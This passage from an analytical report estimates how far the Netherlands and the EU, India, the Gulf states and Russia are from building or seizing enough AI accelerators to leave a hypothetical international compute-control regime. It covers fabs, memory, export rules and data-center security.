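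A Dutch refusal would also take effect slowly. It would first stop other countries' fabs from expanding, while their existing machines kept running.

### Why a tool monopoly is not enough to rebuild

Having enough EUV machines would be the easiest part of a Dutch rebuild. As in Taiwan, the fixed target would take about 17,000 logic wafers. Each wafer needs roughly 15 EUV exposures on a 4-nanometer-class process, and one machine can do perhaps 2,000 exposures a day. One machine could therefore print the critical layers for the whole fixed target in about four months, and ASML makes more than one machine a week.

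The Netherlands lacks almost everything else. It has no leading-edge fab, no memory maker and no accelerator suited to training frontier models, though it does have two other toolmakers, ASM and Besi. ASML's engineers know how to build and run a lithography machine, but few of them have developed the hundreds of other steps that turn a wafer into processors. Those steps can take years even with extensive help. Rapidus had IBM's process, $15 billion of research aid and the cooperation of every toolmaker, and it will still need at least six years from its founding to make an AI chip. A Dutch company starting today under the same conditions would do well to finish by 2033. Having ASML nearby would save it the wait for a machine, but that wait is much shorter than the time needed for the rest of the work.

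If suppliers cooperated, the Netherlands could buy the fixed target for about 1% of its GDP. Getting enough power would be harder than raising the money. The chips would draw power equal to 3% to 5% of the country's peak demand, not counting cooling, and the Dutch grid is so congested that large new users can wait years for a connection.

After a cut-off, the Netherlands would have only the accelerators already in the country, most of them in American companies' data centers. A planned public AI center in Groningen has a budget of about €200 million, which would buy 2% of the fixed target if spent entirely on chips. The Dutch government could try to trade EUV machines for accelerators, and TSMC and Samsung would have good reason to accept, since neither can expand without EUV. But ASML can't finish a machine without parts from San Diego, so the trade would soon need the US government's approval.

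### What Europe could build together

The rest of the European Union could fill some of the Dutch gaps.

| Step | What the EU has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Start-ups such as France's VSORA | A chip proven in frontier training |
| Leading-edge logic | Intel's EUV fab in Leixlip, Ireland | A fab that a European company owns |
| HBM | Nothing | Every step |
| Advanced packaging | Research lines and small plants | Volume production |
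| Lithography | ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf | The American light source |
| Materials | Germany's Siltronic (wafers) and Merck (chemicals) | Most EUV photoresist |

The Irish fab, Europe's only high-volume plant with EUV, makes Intel's server processors on processes roughly comparable to TSMC's 4-nanometer class. Imec, a research center in Belgium, also has EUV machines, including a High-NA model that arrived in March 2026, but it develops processes and doesn't make chips in volume. New fabs will add little leading-edge capacity. Intel canceled a leading-edge plant in Magdeburg, Germany, in 2025, and the plant that TSMC is building in Dresden with three European partners will make chips no more advanced than 12 nanometers. The World Economic Forum notes that much of the EU's roughly $50 billion chip program is going to older processes like these, which suit Europe's carmakers better than its AI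 developers.

Europe's public AI computers are also small. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators, or 3.6% of the fixed target. The EU wants to use a €20 billion fund to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Three of these sites would exceed the fixed target if their chips were B300s. None is finished, and the chips would be designed in America and made in Taiwan, so a shared-control regime would govern the chips unless they arrived before it began.

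Europe's private data centers matter more under a custody regime. The EU very probably has more than 6% to 7% of the accelerators outside the United States and China, which would be enough for the fixed target, but American cloud companies own many of them. To seize them, several governments would have to act together against the United States, their main ally. These governments have shown little interest in such a project. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI, while middle powers concentrate on narrower uses. Europe has people who could use the chips, notably at Mistral, a French AI developer in which ASML took a stake of about 11% in 2025.

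If suppliers cooperated, the EU could afford the fixed target several times over, and the moving target for a year or two. After a cut-off, it would have to take over Intel's Irish fab and design an accelerator for Intel's process. The tool monopoly would help here, because ASML could keep the fab's EUV machines running for as long as its stock of American parts lasted. The Korean estimate of 38 to 52 months for a new chip is a reasonable starting point. But European engineers would also have to learn Intel's process without Intel's help and build packaging lines, so five to seven years seems more realistic.

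Memory could make even that impossible. Europe has had no large DRAM maker since Qimonda failed, so it couldn't even fall back on slower memory, as Huawei does in the 950PR. Starting again could take a decade, as it did for CXMT. Europe's best option would be to buy HBM before a break. The 2.6 million stacks for the fixed target would cost about $1.6 billion at late-2026 prices. Unlike photoresist, memory chips keep for years in dry storage. But the order would alert the Korean suppliers, as an American order would.

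## India: engineers and ambition without advanced fabs

India has a large pool of chip designers, an economy of about $4 trillion and a growing stock of imported AI chips. It has no fab that could produce an accelerator, and unlike Japan and the Netherlands, it makes nothing that every advanced fab needs.

### What India's chip plants make

India's first large commercial fab is under construction in Dholera, Gujarat. Tata Electronics, part of one of India's biggest conglomerates, is building it for about $11 billion with processes licensed from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip (PSMC). Inc42's *Tata's Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India's First Chip* reported that PSMC's chairman expected 28-nanometer chips by the end of 2026 and perhaps 22-nanometer ones later.

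Tata's fab is now set to start later, and with a less advanced process, than expected. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the fab will mainly use a 90-nanometer process at first. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expects commercial operation in mid-2028. Tata says it always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nanometers, although its parent company had given 28 as the starting point in its annual report. The delay of about 18 months is more worrying than the change of process, because new fabs normally begin with an easier one.

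The government has approved 12 chip projects with a total investment of about $17 billion, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Five were in commercial production by September, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). Most of the 12 are plants that package and test chips made elsewhere. *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026) describes one that cost $870 million and will package 200 million chips a year at first. Micron packages memory nearby. These plants provide useful experience, but none of them joins processors to HBM.

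India also has a small state fab at Mohali, which worked with the space agency on a processor for launch vehicles. Its 180-nanometer process is older than anything planned for Dholera. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examines a plan to modernize the fab.

### The missing generations

Chip process names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but each name in the table below marks a generation that engineers had to develop.

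| Process (nanometers) | TSMC's first volume production | Place in India's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2004 | Dholera's main process at first |
| 65 and 55 | 2006 | Dholera, early on |
| 45 and 40 | 2008 | Within Dholera's range |
| 28 | 2011 | The finest process in Tata's deal with PSMC |
| 20 | 2014 | None |
| 16 | 2015 | None |
| 10 | 2017 | None |
| 7 | 2018 | None |
| 5 and 4 | 2020 | None (Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell use these) |

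Dholera's starting process is eight generations behind the H100's, and even its 28-nanometer process will be five behind. TSMC took nine years to advance those five generations, during which it had to learn to expose the same layer several times, build transistors as upright fins and use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters. Those transistors would cover about 6,000 square millimeters at the density of Nvidia's largest 28-nanometer graphics chip, and about four-fifths of a wafer at the density of its 90-nanometer chips.

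India could try to make up for this by making more chips, which looks feasible on paper. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, was a 28-nanometer chip that performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.046 H100e. About 14 million of them would equal the fixed target of 660,000 H100e. At its full planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, Dholera could make that many in two or three months once it had a good 28-nanometer process.

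But that TPU could only run already-trained models. It did integer arithmetic, whereas training needs floating-point numbers, and its memory was about a hundredth as fast as an H100's. Nobody could train a frontier model on 14 million of those TPUs, whatever their total in H100e.

### Why chip designers don't shorten the path much

India's government often says the country has about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers. Many work in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Noida for American companies, including Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, and some design chips for the most advanced manufacturing processes. Making chips also requires kinds of work other than design, so this workforce does not by itself give India a head start in chipmaking.

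Chip designers work on computers, using a fab's design kit and mostly American software to produce a file that the fab turns into masks. They can do this thousands of miles from the nearest fab.

Process engineers turn the design file into chips. They adjust hundreds of steps that affect one another, and when too few chips work, they have to find which step is causing the failures. They learn to do this by running wafers for years. SemiAnalysis argued in an earlier piece about India's fab proposals that the country can't expect to reach advanced processes without experience of older ones.

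Chipmaking machines need specialist engineers to install, tune and repair them, and India has very few of them. Borecraft's *India's chip fabs are arriving without a supply chain to feed them* (2026) reports that India still imports almost all its tools, specialty chemicals, process gases and wafers.

India can design accelerators while it builds fabs, so the slower of the two determines when it can make its own. A new accelerator takes about two years to design. SMIC, the best precedent for a national champion advancing through process generations, began making 28-nanometer chips in 2015 and had a 7-nanometer-class process about six years later. It already had 15 years of experience in 2015, and it hired senior people from TSMC. If Tata has a working 28-nanometer process by 2030 and then matches SMIC's pace, India will reach the 7-nanometer class around 2036. An accelerator design could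 therefore be finished most of a decade before India had a fab able to make it.

India could instead license a leading-edge process for a new fab, as Japan's Rapidus did. That would probably take until at least 2033, as it would in the Netherlands, and Indian engineers have less fab experience than Japanese ones. Either way, India would have to import HBM.

India's chip designers would be more useful if India could use someone else's fab, since they could design an accelerator without a lock for any manufacturer willing to make it. Those who work on American chips might also know enough to help defeat the locks.

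### Accelerators installed and announced

The IndiaAI Mission, a government program with a budget of about $1.1 billion over five years, subsidizes access to AI chips. Private companies buy the chips and rent them to Indian start-ups and researchers at a reduced price. In March 2026 the government counted 38,231 GPUs as "onboarded", according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). This means that companies had committed them to the program, whether or not they were running.

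Only some of the chip types are public. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists the main types in the first round of bidding, and ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* covers the third round. The first two rounds totaled 34,333 chips, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The table uses an assumed value of half an H100e for each chip of unknown type.

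| Chips | Number | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, H100 and H200 | 14,376 | 1.0 | 14,400 |
| First round, other types | 4,041 | 0.5 (assumed) | 2,000 |
| Second round, B200 | 8,192 | 2.27 | 18,600 |
| Second round, other types | 7,724 | 0.5 (assumed) | 3,900 |
| Third round, H100 and H200 | 2,100 | 1.0 | 2,100 |
| Third round, Google Trillium TPUs | 1,050 | 0.93 | 1,000 |
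| Third round, Nvidia L4 | 700 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Total | 38,183 | | About 42,000 |

If all of these chips were running, they would equal 6.4% of the fixed target. Even if every unknown chip were as fast as AMD's MI300X (1.3 H100e), the share would be about 8%.

The installed total is smaller, at about 17,300 GPUs in mid-2025 (Outlook Business, *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*). At the first round's average of 0.89 H100e per chip, that is 15,400 H100e, or 2.3% of the fixed target. More chips have surely arrived since, so the share today is probably between 2% and 6%.

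India has not been short of these chips. By August 2026 the mission had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 1,060 chips for a year. That total may leave out the largest grants, such as the 4,096 H100s set aside for the start-up Sarvam AI, which has since released a 105-billion-parameter model. But a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and the government is likely to encourage the owners to rent their chips to customers abroad. It is also seeking another 10,000 GPUs. In a crisis, the government could requisition many of the chips with little disruption.

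The government's own computers add little to India's AI compute. ProKerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports that 40 public supercomputers together reach 68 petaflops. About 1,000 H100s could match that at the 64-bit arithmetic scientists use. The government has also ordered an AI system for Delhi that is probably equal to 1,100 H100s at most.

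Private plans are far larger. Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race* describes a plan by the Indian company Yotta to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. These would provide 215,000 to 240,000 H100e if they were Blackwell chips, or more than 800,000 if they were Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. The project could therefore supply from a third of the fixed target to more than all of it. Reliance and Google are also planning gigawatt-scale sites in India.

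It is hard to tell how much of this exists yet. Makhana Mornings' *India's data-centre boom needs a clearer capacity count* (2026) notes that announced projects, powered halls and customer commitments measure different stages of construction, and that none shows how heavily the servers are used. There is no public total for the accelerators in India's private data centers. To host the fixed target, India, like Japan, would need to have 6% to 7% of the accelerators outside the United States and China. It seems unlikely to have that many, because its largest known project is still a plan.

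### Money and electricity

India could afford to buy the fixed target, which would cost about $12 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. In July 2026 the government approved $13.3 billion of new subsidies for chip design, equipment and supply chains, 凤凰网科技 reports, on top of the $10 billion chip program it announced in 2021. The new subsidies are more than the fixed target would cost, but less than a third of what Rapidus expects to need for its fab.

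The moving target would cost about $190 billion by the end of 2028, which is more than 4% of India's GDP. Compute Forecast's *Data Centers Dominate India's ₹19.14 Trillion Private Investment Pipeline* describes private investment plans of about that size, but those plans include buildings and other industries, and foreign companies will control some of what gets built.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle. The fixed target would need less than 1% of India's peak demand, which is about 250 gigawatts. India burns mostly its own coal, so a blockade would take longer to cut power to its data centers than to Taiwan's. Suitable buildings are scarcer. All of India's data centers had only about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. Business Today's *India's AI ambitions need more than data centres and GPUs* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Gorilla Technology, which is working with Yotta, named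 power as a constraint, along with the cost of capital and dependence on foreign chips.

### Between the blocs

India buys its accelerators from American companies and runs much of its AI on American clouds. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls India's strategy "hybrid" because India seeks control over data and language models but imports much of the rest.

American export terms are fairly generous at present, but they have changed quickly. In January 2025 Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited India and most other countries to about 50,000 H100e each over several years without special approval, less than 8% of the fixed target. Washington rescinded the rule before it took effect, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. India is not among the five countries that need licenses under the rule of November 2026, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers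 applies there, so Indian companies that rent out chips worldwide will have to check who is using them.

China is an unlikely alternative. The two countries have a disputed border where soldiers died in 2020, and India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Even if both governments changed their minds, meeting the fixed target would take 1.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Those chips would cost at least $26 billion and equal three-quarters of the computing power Huawei produced in 2026. Russia has long sold India weapons, but it has no chip process finer than those Tata has already licensed.

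When the United States refused to sell India a top Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, Indian engineers built their own, the PARAM 8000, within a few years. They used British processors that anyone could buy, so the project is good evidence that India can assemble a large computer from imported chips, but not that it can build one without them.

### If suppliers sell, and if they stop

If foreign companies kept selling unlocked accelerators, India could probably reach the fixed target in one to two years, depending on its place in the queue and how soon it had enough buildings. If every new accelerator had a working lock, India's only dependable source of unlocked ones would be its own production, which is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

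If suppliers cut India off, it could not meet even that date. A cut-off before 2028 would leave Dholera without some of its machines, and a later one would stop the supply of wafers, chemicals and spare parts. India would have only the accelerators already in the country. If those were the mission's 42,000 H100e, smugglers would have to bring in about 620,000 more, nearly as much as Epoch AI thinks China smuggled in through 2025. Indian traders have re-exported AI servers to Russia, but nothing suggests that they could operate on that scale.

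India's realistic route is therefore to buy chips before suppliers fit locks. It has until at least mid-2030 if the regime relies on locks, and less time if custody comes first, because inspectors would register each delivery. India could not hide such a stock from satellites, but it would not need to, because the chips would be legally bought and owned by Indian companies, and it could keep them simply by refusing to hand them over.

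In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects that the mission spends over 40% of its money on computing power, even though computing power gets cheaper every year and a chip is nearly worthless after about eight years. That is a fair criticism of an industrial policy, but waiting for lower prices could be a mistake for a government that wanted a way out of shared control, because the cheaper chips might come with locks.

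## The Gulf states: money and energy, but no chips of their own

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money India would struggle to find. Their sovereign wealth funds hold around $3 trillion. The fixed target of 660,000 H100e would cost less than half a percent of that, and the moving target for the end of 2028 about 6%. Both countries also have plenty of energy and can build quickly. But they have no fab that could make an accelerator and no memory maker, so almost all their AI computing power comes from American-designed chips that the US government has allowed them to have.

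### What is running and what is planned

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium of American companies led by G42, an Emirati AI company. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

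Saudi Arabia's main builder is Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* lists about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs among Humain's plans, which would be about 1.4 million H100e if they were Blackwell chips. Qatar's plans are smaller and more recent.

| Project | Power (megawatts) | Approximate H100e | Status in late 2026 |
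|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 | 253,000 | Due in December |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 | 2.0 million | Expected in early 2028 |
| Whole UAE-US campus | 5,000 | 10 million | Plan under revision |
| Aleria, Abu Dhabi | Not published | 36,000 to 140,000 | Deployed |
| Humain's site for xAI | 500 | 630,000 to 1.0 million | Planned |
| All Humain sites | More than 6,000 | 12 million | Planned |

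The Stargate figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which still put the site's working compute at zero on November 18, 2026. Figures for the other large sites use the same ratio of computing power to megawatts. The December forecast is uncertain because the latest satellite image behind it is a year old and predates the war with Iran. A similar data center in nearby Ajman is more than a year late.

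CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports the only large stock that an Emirati company has deployed. The range in the table depends on how many of the chips are Nvidia's newest. Some may be in a data center that Aleria is adding in the United States. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had licenses for chips in the UAE equal to about 82,000 of Nvidia's A100s, or 26,000 H100e. Together with Stargate's first two buildings, these would give the UAE between 315,000 and 420,000 H100e, roughly half to two-thirds of the fixed target. Without Stargate, it would have at most a quarter.

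These countries could close the gap quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, the shortest time among the ten countries they studied, partly because officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Power is plentiful, but the full campus could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That implies total demand of about 20 gigawatts. Meeting the fixed target would take 3% to 5% of that before cooling, while meeting the moving target for the end of 2028 would take nearly half.

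### The American terms

In November 2025 Washington let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what to expect. Under one public condition of the wider deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for American chips.

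On July 10, 2026, the US made it much easier for the UAE to import advanced AI chips. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies import them without a license. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a list of American companies, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can do the same. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies G42 and its cloud business Core42 as the only Emirati companies with this right. All other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones, still need licenses.

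G42 and Core42 have this right only until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. If they become American, the likely owner of Stargate UAE's chips will answer to the US government as well as to Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not get these terms. Their buyers still need licenses, and the November rule that Morrison Foerster describes restored that requirement for the two states' country groups. The rule's limits on serving Chinese customers also apply throughout the Gulf.

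A limit on the number of chips becomes looser over time as chips get more powerful. Epoch AI notes reports that G42 or its partner Oracle could acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That would provide about 253,000 H100e with current Blackwell chips, but nearly 900,000 with the new Vera Rubin chips, which is more than the fixed target. A regime that wanted to limit what the Gulf could seize would have to set the limit in computing power.

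### Hosting machines that others run

G42 is building Stargate UAE and probably owns the chips, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. xAI will be the first customer of Humain's 500-megawatt site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 775 data center projects in 123 countries, found that such arrangements are common outside the United States.

The researchers began by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They then checked the news stories, government announcements and industry reports it found, and recorded details such as each project's cost, chips and operator. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects had published figures for their computing power, so the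 researchers used investment as a substitute. Investment across the projects totaled $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they ran the biggest ones. Their true share by value could be between 48% and 84%, depending on who operates the projects in the last row. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75%.

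Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook". A government can give orders to its own companies even when their machines are abroad, so Washington could tell an American operator in Abu Dhabi to keep records, drop a customer or shut down a service. The United States has 54% of the world's large data center capacity, and Richardson and colleagues estimate that American law could reach 76% when American-run capacity abroad is included.

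That figure describes legal claims, which a host government willing to use force could ignore. The study does not test which government an operator would obey in a conflict. Its data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain were announced, and mixes planned projects with finished ones. Asking about "sovereign" projects may have favored government-backed ones over ordinary commercial data centers, which American companies often run.

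The host controls the building and the electricity, while the operator controls the passwords, the management software and many of the skilled staff. The host can therefore stop the machines at any time, but would find it much harder to keep them running without the operator.

### If a Gulf government took the machines

Under a custody regime, the UAE could expel the inspectors and the operator and would still have working chips. Emirati engineers would have to reset the servers and install their own software, which might take weeks or months. The state's Technology Innovation Institute has some relevant experience, having released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of 2023. But it trained the model on Amazon's cloud, using about 4,000 A100s, so its engineers got little practice in running a huge cluster themselves.

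How much the UAE could gain depends mostly on the date. At the end of 2026, it would fall short of the fixed target even with Stargate's first two buildings. In early 2028, if construction keeps to Epoch AI's forecast, Stargate UAE alone would hold three times the fixed target. But that would be only about a third of what a leading lab would have at the end of 2027 on the tripling path, and about a ninth of what it would have at the end of 2028.

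Nvidia and the other suppliers would stop providing repairs, spare parts and updates, but the chips would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, faults in GPUs and their memory interrupted training at a rate of about 9 per 100 GPUs a year. Even if every such fault destroyed a chip, a stock of 2 million H100e would take more than a decade to shrink to the fixed target. Cooling equipment and network switches might fail sooner, and a data center in the desert cannot run for long without cooling.

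If a Gulf state seized the chips and their locks worked, the chips would stop running within days, and the Gulf has no fab that could make replacements. A well-timed seizure could still capture a copy of an OpenAI model, though OpenAI would presumably encrypt its models and try to erase them remotely.

The strongest deterrent to the UAE taking the machines is that Washington could freeze the UAE's investments in the United States. Those investments are worth more than $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register notice, which is over 25 times the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI gives as the cost of the complete Stargate UAE.

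The UAE could also threaten to switch the machines off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure would give a country or bloc real influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. At recent growth rates, though, Stargate UAE would be only a little over 1% of the world's stock in early 2028. Losing it would hurt OpenAI but have very little effect on the United States.

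### GlobalFoundries and the limits of money

Abu Dhabi has already tried to buy its way into advanced chipmaking. In 2009 a state investment company, later part of the sovereign fund Mubadala, took control of the factories of AMD, an American chip designer, and renamed the business GlobalFoundries. It soon added Chartered Semiconductor, a Singaporean chipmaker. In 2015 GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip factories, along with their engineers and thousands of patents, and IBM paid it $1.5 billion to do so.

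GlobalFoundries therefore started with working fabs, experienced staff, a rich and patient owner, and suppliers willing to sell it anything, but it still fell behind. It dropped its own 14-nanometer process in 2014 and licensed Samsung's. It then developed a 7-nanometer process and bought EUV machines for its fab in New York State, but abandoned the project in August 2018, before volume production, because it would have had to spend billions more to serve a handful of customers. AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. The finest process GlobalFoundries offers is still in the 12-nanometer class, about three generations behind the one Nvidia used for the H100.

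GlobalFoundries gave up mainly for commercial reasons, so its history does not prove that money can't buy a leading-edge process. A government that cared more about independence than profit might have kept paying, and might have had a 7-nanometer fab by 2019 or 2020, but that fab would have been in New York. GlobalFoundries makes its chips in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and Abu Dhabi shelved its plan for a fab at home more than a decade ago. Mubadala still owned about four-fifths of the company in 2025, but after a break with Washington, other governments would control the factories.

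The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had both discussed building large factory complexes in the UAE, but neither has announced one. To run fabs, the region would have to recruit nearly all its process engineers from abroad and desalinate very large amounts of water. A Gulf project that started now with as much help as Japan's Rapidus had would probably not finish before the mid-2030s, and it would still have to import its memory. If suppliers cut the region off, it could not equip the fab.

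### Whether China could supply the Gulf

Huawei is the only plausible alternative to the American chip designers, but it can't meet demand in China. The fixed target would take three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's 2026 output at only 1% to 2% of American AI chip production.

In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, well under 1% of the fixed target. If Huawei made a million H100e in 2028 and exported a tenth of them to one Gulf state, that state would need nearly seven years at that rate to reach the fixed target. Huawei would have enough chips for large exports only in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030.

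Buying from Huawei would also put the UAE's supply of American chips at risk, since the country has promised to cut its AI ties with China. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its options open. It was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators, though the American ones accounted for more of the investment. If China stayed outside shared control, Saudi Arabia could use Huawei's chips to run finished models, but it could not soon get enough of them to rebuild frontier compute.

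### Within range of Iran

Iran has already attacked data centers in the Gulf. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters. In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, with what they said was a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

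The UAE is now revising its plans. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead with extra protection, while the other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread over several sites. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. Using several sites would limit the damage from a single strike but make it harder to train a large model. Custody would also be harder, because inspectors would have more sites to watch and the underground ones would be harder to see by satellite.

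The war has made building in the Gulf more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Their financial model ranks ten countries by returns on a data center. In it, a prolonged conflict would drop the UAE from first place to sixth, though a short one would leave it only slightly behind the United States.

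Defending the machines is the larger problem for a government thinking of leaving shared control. The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on American interceptors and radar to protect them from Iranian missiles. If either seized American companies' machines, it could lose that protection while its data centers were still in range of those missiles.

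## Russia: old fabs, sanctions and imported servers

Russia has already lost the suppliers that a Gulf government would risk losing if it seized American companies' machines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union stopped selling it advanced chips and the machines to make them. China did not join, so the cut-off is incomplete, but no other large state has faced anything like it for as long. Russia has engineers, energy and long experience evading sanctions, and it has probably gathered about 3% of the fixed target of 660,000 H100e.

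### What Russian fabs can make

Mikron, Russia's leading chipmaker, runs processes from 180 down to 90 nanometers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024). Its chips go into transport cards, internet equipment and a few general-purpose processors. The 90-nanometer process is eight generations behind the one Nvidia used for the H100, and Tata's first process in India will be equally far behind. Mikron also uses 200-millimeter wafers, which have less than half the area of modern standard wafers.

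CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the fab equipment at Element, the group that includes Mikron, dates from before 2000, and that 43% of this older equipment dates from before 1990. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down* puts the share of defective chips from Russian fabs at about half, a high rate for such simple products.

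Russia is adding chipmaking capacity at the same technological level as its existing fabs. NM-Tech plans to make 15,000 wafers a month at 250 and 130 nanometers and is still developing a 90-nanometer process, according to Dexter (2026), in *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц*. The company expects to reach full capacity in 2028. It took over the assets of Angstrem-T, a state-financed company that bought used machines from AMD in the late 2000s and went bankrupt without producing much.

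Russian engineers can design better chips than Russian fabs can make. Two companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed server processors that TSMC manufactured until the invasion. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that TSMC then stopped shipping, leaving more than 300,000 finished or part-finished processors in Taiwan, and that the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong declined to take over for fear of American sanctions. Russia also has no accelerator of its own. CNews reports that in October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in critical state systems for that reason.

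### Targets and delays

Official targets have slipped repeatedly. bne IntelliNews' *Russia revs up microchip production* describes an October 2023 government roadmap with targets of 28-nanometer chips by 2028 and 14-nanometer chips by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* gives 2030 for the 28-nanometer chips.

| Goal | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
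|---|---|---|
| 65-nanometer chips | Mikron's 2011 deal with STMicroelectronics | Deal suspended in 2014, target now 2030 |
| 28-nanometer chips | 2028 | Target moved to 2030 |
| 14-nanometer chips | 2030 | Waiting for the 28-nanometer step |
| Lithography machine for 7-nanometer chips | 2028 | New plan reaches this range by 2037 |

Even 2030 looks too early for 28-nanometer production. Element plans a fab in Tatarstan that would start at 55 to 40 nanometers with help from "technology donors" in China, according to CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026). Dexter (2026) reports in *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* that the plant would move to 28 nanometers after five years. If it opened in 2029, it would reach 28 nanometers in 2034.

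Russia now builds lithography machines, which few countries can do. The first production model, for 350-nanometer chips, should reach a customer in December 2026. Leading chipmakers used that process in the mid-1990s. Russia and Belarus have also built a 130-nanometer machine with a purpose-made laser, according to *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026). For finer work, Russian fabs rely on old ASML machines, some of them reportedly smuggled in.

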